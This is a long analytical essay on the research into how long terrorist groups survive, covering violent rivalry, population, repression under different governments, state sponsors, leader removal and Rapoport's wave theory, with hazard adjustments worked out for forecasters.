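Groups that claim to represent the same people compete for the same recruits and donations. The political scientist Mia Bloom argued that this can lead to outbidding, in which groups use more violence to win support. A group that can't keep up may lose its supporters to a more active rival. Fighting between groups can also drive members away, and Paul Staniland's research on insurgents showed that it can push some to defect to militias that fight for the state.

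Phillips (2015), in *Enemies with Benefits*, nevertheless argues that violent rivalry can help a group survive. Phillips describes four ways this could happen:

- Civilians may take sides. People in Northern Ireland who had suffered political violence, or whose friends or relatives had, were more likely to support militant groups. In Spain, attacks on ETA in the 1980s increased sympathy for it.
- Groups may learn. They can copy a rival's tactics, and they have to adapt to survive its attacks.
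- Members gain another reason to stay. Even if they lose faith in the group's original aims, they may want to defeat the rival, and a common enemy can bring them closer together.
- Rivals can wreck peace talks. In Colombia, right-wing militias known as the Autodefensas repeatedly attacked to prevent government concessions to the FARC and the ELN. Such attacks can keep a group fighting that might otherwise have disarmed.

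Phillips tested the argument on groups active between 1987 and 2005, using original data on violence between them. Groups with violent rivals generally lasted longer. He then separated rivalries between groups with similar political aims, such as Fatah and Hamas, from those between groups with substantially different or opposite aims, such as the IRA and the Ulster Defence Association. Only the second kind was associated with longer survival. He never found that a violent rivalry made a group more likely to end.

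The difference makes sense if groups compete for supporters. A Protestant group in Northern Ireland was unlikely to take recruits from the IRA, but its attacks gave Catholics a reason to want armed protection. Hamas and Fatah both recruit Palestinians, so one can draw supporters away from the other. A stronger rival can also destroy a weaker one. In Sri Lanka in the 1980s, the Tamil Tigers damaged other Tamil groups so badly that those groups gave up terrorism. Phillips considers this perhaps the only clear case of violent rivalry directly ending groups.

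### Counting groups or counting fights

Joseph Young and Laura Dugan reached a different conclusion in 2014, using their list of 2,223 groups active between 1970 and 2010. They argued that competition shortens the lives of all groups except the strongest in a country. They found that "top dogs", the groups that had carried out the most attacks in their country, were less likely to end.

But Young and Dugan measured competition by the number of terrorist groups in the same country, while Phillips measured whether groups actually attacked each other. Suppose a country has six groups. Two are fighting each other, two are allies, and two ignore everyone else. Young and Dugan would count five competitors for every group, while Phillips would count rivals only for the two that are fighting. The same country could therefore provide evidence for both claims if all six groups struggle to find recruits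 but the two that are fighting survive longest.

Phillips had already argued in his dissertation that having more groups in an area should shorten their lives, while direct ties between groups, whether friendly or hostile, should lengthen them. On this view, groups in a crowded country compete for the same limited support, but a specific rival gives members a reason to keep fighting.

In *Violent Competition and Terrorist Restraint*, Polo and Welsh criticize most studies of outbidding for inferring competition from the number of groups. They point out that groups in the same area may cooperate, denounce each other, fight or coexist peacefully, and they measure these relationships instead. They study how much terrorism groups commit, not how long groups last, but the same measure would suit a study of survival.

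The number of groups is also a poor measure of competition when the list contains many aliases, as Young and Dugan's GTD-based list probably does. Suppose two countries each have five real groups, one of which ends within a year. The first country's list is accurate, but the second's also includes ten aliases, each used once and so counted as a group that failed in its first year. The first country appears to have 5 groups and a first-year failure rate of 20 percent, and the second 15 groups and a rate of 73 percent. Competition seems to shorten groups' lives, although the real groups are identical. Nobody knows how much of Young and Dugan's result comes from this error, but it would bias the result in the direction they found.

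Phillips's result has a different problem, because having a rival may be a sign of strength. Colombia's right-wing militias fought the FARC because it was already large and well established. Phillips accounted for the possibility that only strong or durable groups have rivals, and still found a link between rivalry and survival. But measures of strength are crude, and if they miss part of a group's support, some of this bias would remain. The finding about top dogs is open to a similar objection, since ranking groups by total attacks favors those that have lasted longer.

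Differences in measurement therefore explain much of the dispute, but probably not all of it. If competition for the same supporters is as harmful as Young and Dugan argue, violent rivalry between groups with similar aims should make those groups end sooner, but Phillips found no sign that it does. A fair test would include both measures in one model, use a list of groups without aliases, and separate groups that seek the same supporters from those that don't.

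For now, a forecaster shouldn't change a group's hazard just because its country has many other groups. A violent rival with different aims is a reason to lower the hazard slightly, but only if the forecast hasn't already accounted for the group's strength. A rival with similar aims is no reason to change it unless the rival is much stronger than the group and trying to wipe out its competitors, as the Tamil Tigers did.

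## Adjusting for the country and the state's response

How long a group survives depends partly on its country and on what the government does. The Tamil Tigers, for example, outlasted their Tamil rivals, but the Sri Lankan army destroyed them in 2009 after a long war. A forecaster can look up a country's population or terrain, but the effects of government action are harder to estimate because governments treat strong groups differently from weak ones.

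### What ten studies found about countries

Phillips compared ten global studies that account for traits of both the group and the country. The table shows how many of them linked each country trait to longer or shorter survival.

| Country trait | Studies that tested it | Longer survival | Shorter survival | Mixed results | No link, or mostly none |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Larger population | 8 | 4 | 0 | 3 | 1 |
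| Greater wealth | 10 | 1 | 3 | 1 | 5 |
| Democracy | 10 | 0 | 0 | 3 | 7 |
| Ethnic diversity | 5 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 4 |

Population has the best record as a predictor of survival, but the evidence is weaker than four positive results would suggest. Several of the studies use the same RAND list, and two of the four results come from Phillips's studies of alliances and rivalries.

The result for democracy is surprising, because political scientists often use the type of government to explain why some countries suffer more terrorism than others. But the amount of terrorism in a country also depends on how many groups form and how often they attack. Democracy could make it easier to start a group without helping any one group last. Gaibulloev and Sandler expected democracy to help groups last, since democracies limit government power and protect freedom of association. Only some of their models supported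 this.

A country's wealth could lengthen or shorten a terrorist group's life. A rich country has more skilled recruits, but it also has fewer discontented citizens and more money for counterterrorism.

### Hiding in a large population

The usual explanation for the effect of population is that a group's members are harder to find in a larger population. Two hundred members make up one in 25,000 people in a country of 5 million, but one in 2.5 million in a country of 500 million.

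Daxecker and Hess (2012), in *Repression Hurts*, estimated the effect of population with a proportional-hazards model of 539 groups in 85 countries between 1976 and 2006. Groups in a country of about 360 million people had a 38 percent lower hazard of ending than similar groups in a country of about 7 million. A second model, which assumed a Weibull curve, put the expected lifespan at 10.9 years in the smaller country and 20.5 years in the larger one.

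A larger population does not necessarily make it easier for a group to hide, because a country with a hundred times as many people probably has about a hundred times as many police officers. Daxecker and Hess's coefficients imply that in a country with ten times the population, the hazard of defeat by the government is about 32 percent higher, whereas it should be lower if large populations shielded groups. The hazard of a settlement is 38 percent lower, and that of a victory for the group is 54 percent lower.

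Groups in large countries therefore seem to last longer because they are less likely to win or settle. A large state may be able to tolerate a campaign in one province for decades, while a small one has to respond. These estimates rest on only 94 settlements and 21 victories, so the explanation is tentative.

The average country in this sample has about 50 million people, averaged on a logarithmic scale. Relative to that, the model gives a hazard multiplier of about 1.3 for a country of 5 million and 0.67 for one of 1.4 billion. Only half of the studies found a clear link with population, so multipliers of about 1.15 and 0.8 are safer.

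### Terrain, coastlines and ethnic division

Mountains and jungles can hide camps. Gaibulloev and Sandler found that groups were less likely to end if their base country had a larger tropical area, and more likely to end if it was landlocked. They suggest that groups without access to a coast have more trouble moving people and weapons in and out.

Both measures are crude. Tropical territory includes farmland and cities as well as jungle, and it is measured for the whole country, though a group may occupy only one valley. Afghanistan has no coast, yet the Taliban survived there through two decades of war with foreign armies. Groups based in the Middle East also lasted longer, which Gaibulloev and Sandler attribute to local support, large pools of recruits and some permissive governments. If they are right, it is better to check whether a particular group has those advantages than to rely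 on its region.

Gaibulloev and Sandler expected groups to survive best at an intermediate level of ethnic division, because a very homogeneous society is hostile to dissent and a very diverse one may absorb it. One of the five studies in Phillips's table found a non-linear relationship, and the other four found no consistent relationship. These results don't refute the idea, since a test that looks only for a straight-line relationship would miss a peak in the middle, but they give a forecaster no reason to adjust for ethnic division.

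### State sponsors

Some groups receive money, weapons, intelligence or shelter from a foreign government. David Carter's *A Blessing or a Curse?* (2012) tested whether this help makes groups last longer. Carter distinguished a group's ability to hold itself together from the risk that the state it attacks will eliminate it by force.

Resources from a sponsor helped groups maintain themselves. But when the sponsor also gave them a safe haven on its own territory, they were more likely to be eliminated by force. Carter explains this by the sponsor's incentives. If a group attacks from the sponsor's territory, the target state may send its army or air force there. The sponsor can avoid this by telling the target state where to find the group, which it knows because it provided the shelter.

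A group can survive losing a state sponsor, even if it loses its leader as a result. Syria sheltered Abdullah Öcalan, the leader of the Kurdistan Workers' Party, until Turkey threatened to go to war in 1998. Syria then expelled him, and Turkish agents captured him in Kenya a few months later. His group fought on and announced its dissolution only in 2025.

A sponsor helps a group survive only if it lowers the group's risk of falling apart by more than it raises the risk of being destroyed. Suppose a group has a 5 percent chance each year of falling apart and a 3 percent chance of being destroyed, for a total of about 8 percent. If a sponsor's money cuts the first risk to 3 percent, the total falls to 6 percent. If the group also moves to the sponsor's territory and its risk of destruction doubles to 6 percent, the total rises to 9 percent, which is higher than it was without a sponsor.

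Bases in several countries may still help, since a group can leave a host that turns hostile, but a group that depends on one protector has nowhere else to go. A sponsor that sends only money and weapons is a reason to lower the estimated hazard, but a single safe haven is not, especially if the target is strong enough to threaten the host.

### Repression under different types of government

Daxecker and Hess mainly wanted to know how repression affects survival. They measured repression with the Political Terror Scale, which runs from 1, for countries with a secure rule of law, to 5, for countries where state terror reaches the whole population. They measured democracy on a second scale, from −10 to 10.

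On average, repression had no significant link to survival. The researchers then allowed its effect to vary with the type of government. Raising repression from 1.5 to 4.5 lowered the hazard of a group ending by 33 percent in full democracies, but raised it by 76 percent in countries scoring −3 on the democracy scale. The table shows these results as hazard ratios, along with two intermediate values calculated from the same coefficients.

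| Democracy score | Hazard under high repression, relative to low |
|---|---|
| 10 (full democracy) | 0.67 |
| 6 (lowest score that counts as a democracy) | 0.9 |
| 0 | 1.4 |
| −3 | 1.76 |

Repression makes almost no difference around a score of 5, and little in countries that barely qualify as democracies. A country at −3 is also far from a complete dictatorship. The model would give a ratio near 3 at −10, but this assumes that the effect keeps growing at the same rate.

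Daxecker and Hess give three reasons why repression could help groups survive in a democracy:

- People who consider the police unfair stop giving them information.
- Harsh measures create sympathy and recruits. In Northern Ireland, internment without trial, curfews and mass searches brought the IRA a wave of new members.
- Voters may remove leaders whose methods they consider excessive, and the resulting changes of policy make counterterrorism less consistent.

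Authoritarian governments face less of this reaction. Their citizens already expect abuse and cooperate out of fear, the state can suppress news of what it does, and its leaders depend less on elections.

The deterrence explanation fits less well with how groups end. In countries at −3, the coefficients imply that high repression nearly quadruples the hazard of a political settlement, but there is no sign that it makes defeat by the government more likely. Groups there may end sooner because they agree to a settlement.

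These results also suggest why democracy has no clear effect in most studies. Under low repression, a group in a full democracy has about 1.6 times the hazard of one in a country at −3. Under high repression, it has only about 0.6 times the hazard. The expected lifespans in the Weibull model show the same reversal:

| | Low repression | High repression |
|---|---|---|
| Full democracy | 13.5 years | 20.6 years |
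| Country at −3 | 25.5 years | 12.9 years |

If a study leaves out repression, it averages over both columns and finds little effect. Forecasters should therefore consider the two traits together. Allies also appear to help groups most in authoritarian states, which may offset some of the effect of repression there.

The main result held when Daxecker and Hess used another measure of human rights and when they left out insurgent groups. Two other lists of groups, one based on the GTD, gave largely consistent results.

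### The loss of a leader

In *Targeting Top Terrorists*, Bryan Price (2012) studied what happens to groups when the authorities capture or kill their top leader. He analyzed the survival of 207 groups between 1970 and 2008.

Price argues that removing a leader can end a group only if leaders matter to its success and are hard to replace. He believes both are true of terrorist groups because they are violent, secret and based on values. Violent groups tend to rely on a leader's charisma. Secrecy discourages leaders from writing down procedures that a successor could follow. A group that recruits through beliefs needs a leader who can express them, while a drug cartel can attract a new manager with money.

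Jenna Jordan (2012) reports in *Article Review 15*, a review of Price's study, that the data included 204 leader removals and that groups that had lost a leader this way were an estimated 3.6 to 6.7 times as likely to end as groups that had not. Whether the authorities killed or captured the leader made no detectable difference. Nationalist groups withstood the loss better than religious ones. *Leadership Decapitation and the End of Terrorist Groups*, International Security's policy brief on the study, adds that the higher mortality holds for groups of different sizes.

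Losing a leader had less effect on older groups, and after about 20 years it made little if any difference. Jordan had found the same threshold, so the two sides of the debate agree on this point. American forces killed Osama bin Laden in 2011, when al-Qaeda was 23 years old, and the organization survived him.

Older groups may have learned how to replace leaders. Jordan points out that a group built on a leader's charisma can develop rules for recruitment and succession that no longer depend on one person. Al-Qaeda in Iraq and its successor kept bureaucratic records even though doing so put them at risk. It is also possible that most groups that couldn't survive without their founder ended before age 20.

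### Jordan's reply to Price

Jordan's 2009 study, *When Heads Roll*, concluded that removing leaders was ineffective and might even keep alive groups that would otherwise have dissolved. She counted a removal as successful only if the group ended within two years. Price considers that standard arbitrary and too strict, because the damage from losing a leader may take longer to show.

Jordan replies that only about 30 percent of the groups in Price's data ended within two years of losing their leader. If a group ends ten years after the loss, something else may well have ended it. She also objects that Price treats every terrorist group as dependent on its leader, so his theory can't explain why most of them survived the loss.

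Price's and Jordan's figures are compatible. If groups of this kind normally have a 5 percent chance of ending each year, a hazard ratio of 3.6, the low end of Price's range, raises that to about 17 percent. At that rate, 31 percent of groups would end within two years, almost exactly the share Jordan cites. Removing a leader can more than triple the hazard while most groups still survive two years, because the hazard was low to begin with.

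Her doubt about later endings makes it easier to defend raising the hazard for the two years after the loss than raising it permanently. The increase should also depend on the group's age. If the ratio starts at 3.6 for a new group and shrinks by the same proportion each year until it reaches 1 at age 20, it is about 2.6 at age 5, 1.9 at age 10 and 1.4 at age 15. This schedule is only an interpolation between two findings. It also fits established groups better than tiny ones, because Price included only groups that posed a real threat to a state. When police break up a small cell, they often arrest the leader and everyone else together.

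### How states' choices distort the estimates

Governments are likely to reserve their harshest measures for groups that already look dangerous and durable. A simple comparison of groups that faced a crackdown with groups that didn't therefore can't separate the effect of the crackdown from the reasons for it. A country's population and mountains don't raise this problem, because a government can't change them in response to a group's strength.

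Suppose a region has 100 strong groups with a 4 percent yearly hazard and 100 weak ones with a 12 percent hazard. Governments crack down on 80 of the strong groups and 20 of the weak ones, and the crackdowns have no effect. The targeted groups have an average hazard of 5.6 percent, compared with 10.4 percent for the others, so crackdowns appear to protect groups. Even if crackdowns raised every target's hazard by half, the average among targets would be only 8.4 percent, and crackdowns would still appear protective.

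Groups lasted longer where the base country spent more on its military, but this may be because durable groups cause governments to spend more. The link disappeared when Gaibulloev and Sandler used the previous year's spending, which fits that explanation.

The same problem could affect the results on repression. About 30 percent of the democracies in Daxecker and Hess's data score 4 or higher on the terror scale, a level at which murders, disappearances and torture are common. Democracies probably reach that level mostly when they are fighting a serious enemy, so long-lived groups may cause the repression. If this happened everywhere, repression would also go with longer survival in non-democracies, but there it went with shorter survival. The bias could still be confined to democracies, since authoritarian governments often repress people whether or not they face a strong group. It is therefore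 less certain that repression prolongs groups' survival in democracies than that it shortens their survival elsewhere.

Estimates of how well removing leaders works could be biased in either direction. States put more effort into hunting the leaders of strong groups, which would make removal look less effective than it is. But a leader is also easier to catch when his group is falling apart and its members are talking to the police, which would make removal look more effective. Price found that groups were also more likely to end after a leader resigned or the members forced him out, which hints at the second problem, because leaders probably leave groups that are already failing. The loss of a sponsor is similarly hard to assess, because a government may betray a group only after deciding that the group will lose.

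Patrick Johnston made a better comparison, between successful and failed attacks on insurgent leaders from 1975 to 2003. In both cases, the state had decided that the leader was worth attacking, and luck often determined whether he survived. Successful attacks made wars more likely to end and governments more likely to win.

Jordan objects that groups which survived a failed attempt may have lost leaders on other occasions, and that the comparison should include groups that never lost one. But adding those groups would bring back the original problem, since states may have left them alone because they were weak. A more serious limitation for forecasting is that Johnston studied the end of wars, not the lifespans of terrorist groups, and many insurgents keep fighting under another name after a war ends. His results make it more likely that losing a leader shortens some groups' lives, but they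 don't show by how many years.

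## Placing a group in its generation

The ideas that bring people into terrorist groups can lose their appeal within a few decades. A Marxist group founded in West Germany in 1970 could recruit from a large student movement. One founded there in 1990 would have found far fewer volunteers, although the country's size and terrain had not changed. A forecaster may therefore need to consider when a group formed as well as where.

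The best-known theory about this comes from David Rapoport, who also made the 90 percent claim. He divided modern terrorism into four waves, each lasting about a generation, in which groups in many countries shared a driving ideology.

### The four waves

Rapoport described the waves in his 2002 essay, *The Four Waves of Rebel Terror and September 11*. According to a Lawfare review of his last book, the essay seemed to be just what lecturers needed when they suddenly had to design courses on terrorism. The table combines that essay with his later writing.

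| Wave | Approximate dates | Triggering events | Typical methods | How it ebbed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anarchist | 1880s–1920s | Disappointment with Tsar Alexander II's reforms in Russia | Assassinating rulers and officials, robbing banks | First World War |
| Anticolonial | 1920s–1960s | Treaty of Versailles, 1919 | Killing police officers, hit-and-run attacks on troops | European empires dissolved |
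| New Left | 1960s–1990s | Vietnam War | Hijackings and kidnappings | States defeated the groups, and the Cold War ended |
| Religious | 1979 onward | Iranian Revolution, Soviet invasion of Afghanistan | Suicide bombings | Still active in 2026 |

Each trigger raised hopes by showing that a powerful government was vulnerable. Alexander II freed Russia's serfs in 1861, then reformed the courts and relaxed censorship. The changes came too slowly for the people they had encouraged, and some of them began assassinating officials. The telegraph, daily newspapers and railroads helped their methods spread to other countries. Earlier American groups such as the Ku Klux Klan had no foreign imitators, so Rapoport doesn't count them as part of a wave.

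Methods changed partly because groups learned from their predecessors. Most anticolonial groups stopped assassinating prominent politicians because it often backfired. They killed police officers instead, to force the government to send in soldiers, whose clumsy reprisals would turn civilians against the government. New Left groups hijacked more than 100 planes in the 1970s and found that companies would pay large ransoms for kidnapped executives. In the 1980s, suicide bombings drove American and other foreign troops out of Lebanon, and groups elsewhere adopted the tactic.

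### Why a wave should last about a generation

The theory explains the length of a wave through the people who take part in it:

1. An unexpected political event impresses young people in many countries.
2. The change they hoped for doesn't come, and a few of them turn to terrorism.
3. Their groups copy one another's aims and methods.
4. Governments learn to fight these groups or grant some of their demands, while the original members grow older.
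5. The next generation is not inspired by the same cause, so few people replace those who leave.

Rapoport wrote that the "dreams that inspire fathers lose their attractiveness for the sons." He estimated that the first three waves each lasted 40 to 45 years, though he described the New Left wave as somewhat shorter.

He suggested that the New Left wave was short partly because its groups relied on foreign partners. Their commitment to world revolution alienated potential supporters at home. The German Revolutionary Cells, for example, joined Palestinian hijackings to try to free German prisoners, but found their partners had other priorities.

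### How a wave outlives its groups

A wave can last 40 years even if few of its groups do, because new groups replace those that disappear. Rapoport put the average life of a New Left organization at two years and noted that organizations usually disappear before their wave does.

The number of active groups depends on how many form and how long they last:

active groups = new groups per year × average lifespan in years

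If 25 groups form each year and last two years on average, about 50 are active at any time, and 1,000 will have existed over a 40-year wave. If 10 form each year, the number of active groups falls to 20, even though groups last just as long on average. If no new groups form and each group's risk of ending stays constant, only about 4 of the original 50 remain after five years.

A wave can therefore end without its groups becoming more likely to end in a given year. Rapoport wrote that a wave disappears when it can no longer inspire new organizations, so his criterion is how many groups form.

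Rapoport (2016) wrote in *It Is Waves, Not Strains* that about 200 groups were active in the 1980s, mostly from the New Left wave, but only 40 in the 1990s. He suggested that the religious wave has fewer groups because a major religion has a larger audience than any nation. The figure of 40 probably comes from a narrow list. Gaibulloev and Sandler's data contain about 150 active groups in an average year between 1970 and 2007.

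A few groups outlive their wave, sometimes by changing their methods or aims. The Tamil Tigers, a secular group, adopted suicide bombing after training in Hezbollah's camps. ETA combined Marxism with Basque nationalism, and such groups came to emphasize nationalism because it appealed to more people. A group can also survive without adapting. The Internal Macedonian Revolutionary Organization, which dated from the anarchist wave, was still assassinating politicians in the 1930s. Rapoport considered this one reason it always failed, but it had lasted for decades.

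These examples don't show that adapting helps groups survive, because groups that adapted and still collapsed are easier to overlook. A fair test would include all groups that were active when their wave began to decline, and compare how long those that adapted survived with how long the others did.

### What the theory predicts about survival

If a cause gradually loses its appeal, groups founded late in its wave should find fewer recruits. A group that loses 20 percent of its members each year to arrest or resignation would level off at 100 members with 20 recruits a year, but at 25 members with 5 recruits a year. Gaibulloev and Sandler's more cautious estimates imply that a group a quarter the size of another has about 25 to 50 percent higher odds of ending in a given year. A late start might matter roughly that much, although their estimates probably overstate the effect of size.

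The prediction is uncertain because fewer groups may be competing for those recruits. If the numbers of recruits and groups both fall by half, each group can recruit as many people as before. The wave would then shrink without late groups becoming more fragile.

To test this, researchers could compare left-wing groups founded in the 1970s with those founded in the late 1980s, using only each group's first five years so that the groups are the same age. They would also need to account for changes that affected every kind of group, such as better policing. Suppose the yearly hazard was 8 percent for the early left-wing groups and 14 percent for the late ones, while for nationalist groups in the same countries it rose from 7 to 8 percent. The left-wing hazard rose by a factor of 1.75 and the nationalist hazard by a factor of 1.14, which leaves an increase by a factor of about 1.5 (1.75 / 1.14)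 specific to left-wing groups.

Even this result could come from the Soviet collapse, which deprived some left-wing groups of support. If the ideology was already losing its appeal, groups founded in the early 1980s should have fared worse than earlier ones even before 1989. The 2011 survival study by Blomberg, Gaibulloev and Sandler included the decade in some models, but a single decade effect for all groups can't test a theory in which ideologies rise and fall at different times.

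The theory also predicts that the religious wave will fade. Adding 40 to 45 years to 1979 gives an end between 2019 and 2024, and in 2002 Rapoport expected the wave to last another 20 to 25 years if it followed the earlier pattern. The best test is the number of new religious groups each year, since a few old organizations can keep the number of attacks high long after new ones stop forming. Researchers should decide in advance what counts as fading, such as five straight years with fewer than half as many new groups as at the peak, so that they don't treat a single quiet year as confirmation.

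### Rasler and Thompson's test

In *Looking for Waves of Terrorism*, Rasler and Thompson (2009) tested the theory on transnational attacks in the ITERATE data from 1968 to 2004. They searched for information on 1,483 groups and identified the ideology of 763. The four categories they report contain only 671 groups: 18 anarchist, 186 nationalist, 251 left-wing and 216 religious. The identified groups accounted for about 44 percent of all attacks.

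The table shows the average number of attacks and deaths per year in the two halves of the period.

| Type of group | Attacks, 1968–1986 | Attacks, 1987–2004 | Deaths, 1968–1986 | Deaths, 1987–2004 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anarchist | 1.5 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.3 |
| Nationalist | 65.2 | 32.0 | 113.4 | 98.4 |
| Left-wing | 40.8 | 33.8 | 44.4 | 30.6 |
| Religious | 14.9 | 23.8 | 36.6 | 144.1 |

Yearly figures show a clearer pattern for left-wing groups. Their attacks increased from the late 1960s to the early 1990s, then fell back to their starting level. Religious attacks increased through most of the period and became deadlier, going from about 2.5 deaths per attack to 6. These figures exclude the deaths on September 11, 2001, because ITERATE lists the attackers as unknown.

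Rasler and Thompson listed eight patterns they expected to find if Rapoport's theory was right, and they reported that seven appeared. The eighth, an increase in bombings, occurred only among religious groups. They concluded that the data strongly support the theory.

The data support a succession of ideologies, but they fit Rapoport's timing less well. He thought the New Left wave began to decline in the 1980s, but left-wing attacks kept increasing until the early 1990s. Nationalist groups also carried out the most attacks for much of the period he assigned to the New Left. Part of this mismatch may come from how the researchers labeled groups. For example, they would probably have counted the Palestine Liberation Organization as nationalist, while Rapoport treated it as a central organization of the New Left wave.

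A record of 37 years is also shorter than one full wave, so it can't show that waves regularly last a generation. And a count of attacks doesn't show how long groups lasted or how many formed. An earlier study by Ami Pedahzur, William Eubank and Leonard Weinberg provides better evidence on how many formed. As Rasler and Thompson summarize it, the number of groups peaked in the 1970s and 1980s with a mixture of ideologies, and religious groups made up most of the new ones in the 1990s.

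### Four strains in parallel

Parker and Sitter (2016) argue in *The Four Horsemen of Terrorism* that the waves don't exist. They describe four strains of terrorism, all dating from the 1850s and 1860s: nationalist, socialist, religious and exclusionist, which includes racist and fascist groups. Each strain has continued or reappeared since, and groups learn from one another across strains and generations.

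Terrorist groups have learned from one another in many cases. Yitzhak Shamir, who led the Jewish group Lehi in British-ruled Palestine, took the code name "Michael" in honor of the Irish leader Michael Collins. In 1992 Israel expelled 415 Palestinian activists to Lebanon, where the Shia group Hezbollah trained some of them even though they were Sunni. Hamas later boasted that it had learned from Hezbollah how to carry out a bus bombing that killed 22 people in Tel Aviv in 1994.

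Rapoport replied that terrorism can come in waves even if groups learn from one another, and that Parker and Sitter offered no evidence against surges and declines. They regard New Left terrorism as an uninterrupted continuation of anarchist terrorism, but he asked why the two were more than 40 years apart and used such different methods. Parker and Sitter's account also has a gap in the religious strain, which they describe as dormant for more than half a century after the 1850s.

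Both sides can be partly right, because an ideology can survive for 150 years while the number of groups that follow it rises and falls. In the ITERATE data, left-wing groups appear to follow a wave. Nationalist groups better fit the idea of a lasting strain, since they remained common even as their attacks declined.

But the period can affect how nationalist groups end. Rapoport notes that anticolonial campaigns often succeeded because European powers were already giving up their empires. Later groups in Northern Ireland, the Basque Country and Corsica faced governments that did not see themselves as colonial powers, and lasted for a long time without winning. Since victory also counts as an ending, a nationalist group could have a longer recorded life in a period when victory is less likely.

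### Whether the history fits the model

The historian Millington (2024) argues in *Bad history* that Rapoport selected dates and cases to fit his wave theory. Millington recommends abandoning the theory and studying particular campaigns in detail. He mainly criticizes the idea of a generation, which was missing from the version Rapoport published in 1999. Rapoport also wrote in that version that no one could predict when the religious wave would end.

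The anticolonial wave illustrates the problem. Most of its terrorism came at least 25 years after the Treaty of Versailles, the event that supposedly inspired its members. People who were 17 to 25 years old in 1919 were 43 to 51 by the end of the Second World War. Rapoport acknowledged that the Second World War strengthened the wave, but still dated the wave from the First World War.

The typical age of terrorists also makes a 40-year wave hard to explain. In 1999 Rapoport wrote that very few active terrorists reach the age of 30. If a wave depended on one group of young people, it should last little more than a decade. If younger recruits keep replacing them, there is no obvious reason for the wave to end after 40 years. Researchers who study generations have proposed lengths of 15 or 30 years, and Millington found no clear reason for Rapoport's choice of 40.

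Rapoport's dates also changed. His 2022 book extended the New Left wave into the 1990s but elsewhere described it as effectively over within 15 years. He explained leaving out right-wing groups in 2004 by saying that governments were often behind them, and in 2011 by saying that he had lacked the time and space. In his reply to Parker and Sitter, he placed right-wing groups in every wave, usually as opponents of the groups that defined it.

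Jeffrey Kaplan, the theory's most prominent defender, compares it to the historian Arthur Schlesinger's theory that American politics moves in cycles. Both deal with broad cultural trends, so a few exceptions don't refute them. In an interview with Rapoport, Kaplan also argued that militants often become disillusioned by about 50 and feel they have wasted their lives. This could explain why individuals leave, but not why new recruits stop replacing them. When Kaplan asked why some groups outlast their wave, Rapoport said he wasn't sure he had the answer.

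Millington's objections weaken the generational explanation more than they weaken the observation that different ideologies dominate at different times. A forecaster can use the observation without accepting the explanation, but then has no reason to expect a wave to end after any particular number of years.

### Candidates for a fifth wave

Rapoport's own forecasts changed. In 2004 he suggested that the religious wave could disappear by 2025, and he repeated this in 2013 and 2017. But in a 2016 article he wrote that the invasion of Iraq had revived Sunni terrorism and might prolong the wave. In 2021, after the attack on the US Capitol, he implied that a fifth, far-right wave had begun. According to Millington, Rapoport rejected that idea in his 2022 book, partly because no new wave had ever emerged in the last decade of an old one.

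Other researchers have proposed environmental terrorism or lone attackers using new technology as the fifth wave, but the far right is the leading candidate. Its supporters in different countries share ideas and admire the same attackers, and its violence has drawn many researchers to the question of a fifth wave. Millington warns that the theory leads people to expect a new wave in the 2020s, which makes them likely to find signs of one.

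Deadly far-right attacks today are not enough to show that a new wave has begun, because such attacks also happened in earlier periods. Parker and Sitter's history includes the Ku Klux Klan, which killed an estimated 3,000 freed slaves between 1865 and 1876, and a neofascist bomb that killed 84 people at Bologna's train station in 1980. Evidence of a wave would be a sustained increase in such attacks in many countries at about the same time.

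The *Global Terrorism Index 2026* provides little evidence of a new wave so far. Deaths from terrorism in Western countries rose by 280 percent in 2025, but only to 57, or about 1 percent of the world total. Jihadist attacks contributed to the increase, including the shooting that killed 15 people at Bondi Beach in Australia. Politically motivated attacks rose by almost 20 percent worldwide, but 75 percent of the deaths linked to political ideology were in South America. The ELN and factions that left the FARC, all remnants of the New Left wave, probably caused many of those deaths.

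Even if a far-right wave has begun, it may produce few terrorist groups. Lone attackers carried out 93 percent of fatal attacks in the West over the past five years, so group survival rates would be of little use in estimating how long such a wave might last.

### Whether religious terrorism is declining

According to the *Global Terrorism Index 2026*, deaths from terrorism worldwide fell by 28 percent in 2025, and attacks fell by almost 22 percent. Islamic State was active in seven fewer countries than the year before. Three of the four deadliest organizations killed fewer people than in 2024, while the Pakistani Taliban killed more. One would expect these changes if the religious wave were starting to fade.

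But all four of these organizations are jihadist, and they still caused most deaths from terrorism. The religious wave was still active in 2026, after 47 years, which is longer than the 40 to 45 years the theory allows. Some of its violence had moved to sub-Saharan Africa, where attacks by Islamic State almost doubled, from 111 to 221, while they fell by 39 percent in the Middle East and North Africa.

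A fall in deaths can also mean that groups are gaining ground. The *Global Terrorism Index 2026* attributes part of the improvement in sub-Saharan Africa to jihadists attacking civilians less as they try to win support in newly captured territory. Deaths caused by al-Shabaab fell for the third year in a row, yet its fighters advanced to within 50 kilometers of Somalia's capital. In early 2026, more than 20,000 people escaped from camps and prisons in Syria that held Islamic State fighters and their families, which could give the group new recruits.

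A one-year decline is too short to confirm the end of a wave, particularly since it may be temporary, according to the index. A count of new religious groups would be a better test, but the index's summary doesn't include one. For now, a forecaster has no good reason to raise the hazard of a religious group just because its wave has passed its expected end.

### Using waves in a forecast

The theory's most practical lesson is to compare a group with others that have a similar ideology and formed at about the same time. For an Islamist group founded in the Sahel in 2024, other Islamist groups founded since about 2015 are a better comparison than the Marxist groups of the 1970s.

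Cohorts are often small, however. If 3 of 12 comparable groups ended within a year, the first-year failure rate is 25 percent, but the 95 percent confidence interval runs from about 5 to 57 percent. The forecast should therefore rest mostly on the broader base rate.

A separate multiplier for the wave could count the same evidence twice. Most religious groups in the data are recent, so the adjustment for religion already partly reflects their period. A wave adjustment makes more sense when the number of new groups with the same ideology has fallen for several years, which suggests that recruits are becoming scarce.

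Analysts should also forecast the violence separately from the group. Suppose three groups in a country fight for the same cause, and each has a 10 percent chance of ending in any given year. Each has a 59 percent chance of surviving five years, but the chance that at least one survives is 93 percent if their endings are independent. That figure would be lower if the same development, such as a successful police campaign or a loss of public support, could end several of them. New groups, possibly founded by members of a defeated one, would raise the chance that someone is still fighting for the cause.

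## Estimating the survival of one group

An analyst forecasting how long a particular group will last has to combine its size, goals, allies, country and generation into one estimate. Some of these traits predict survival consistently across studies, while others rarely do.

### Which predictors recur

The ten global studies that Phillips compared tested traits of both the groups and their countries. The table shows the results for the group traits.

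| Group trait | Studies that tested it | Longer survival | Shorter survival | Mixed results | No link, or mostly none |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Larger size | 7 | 6 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Allies | 3 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
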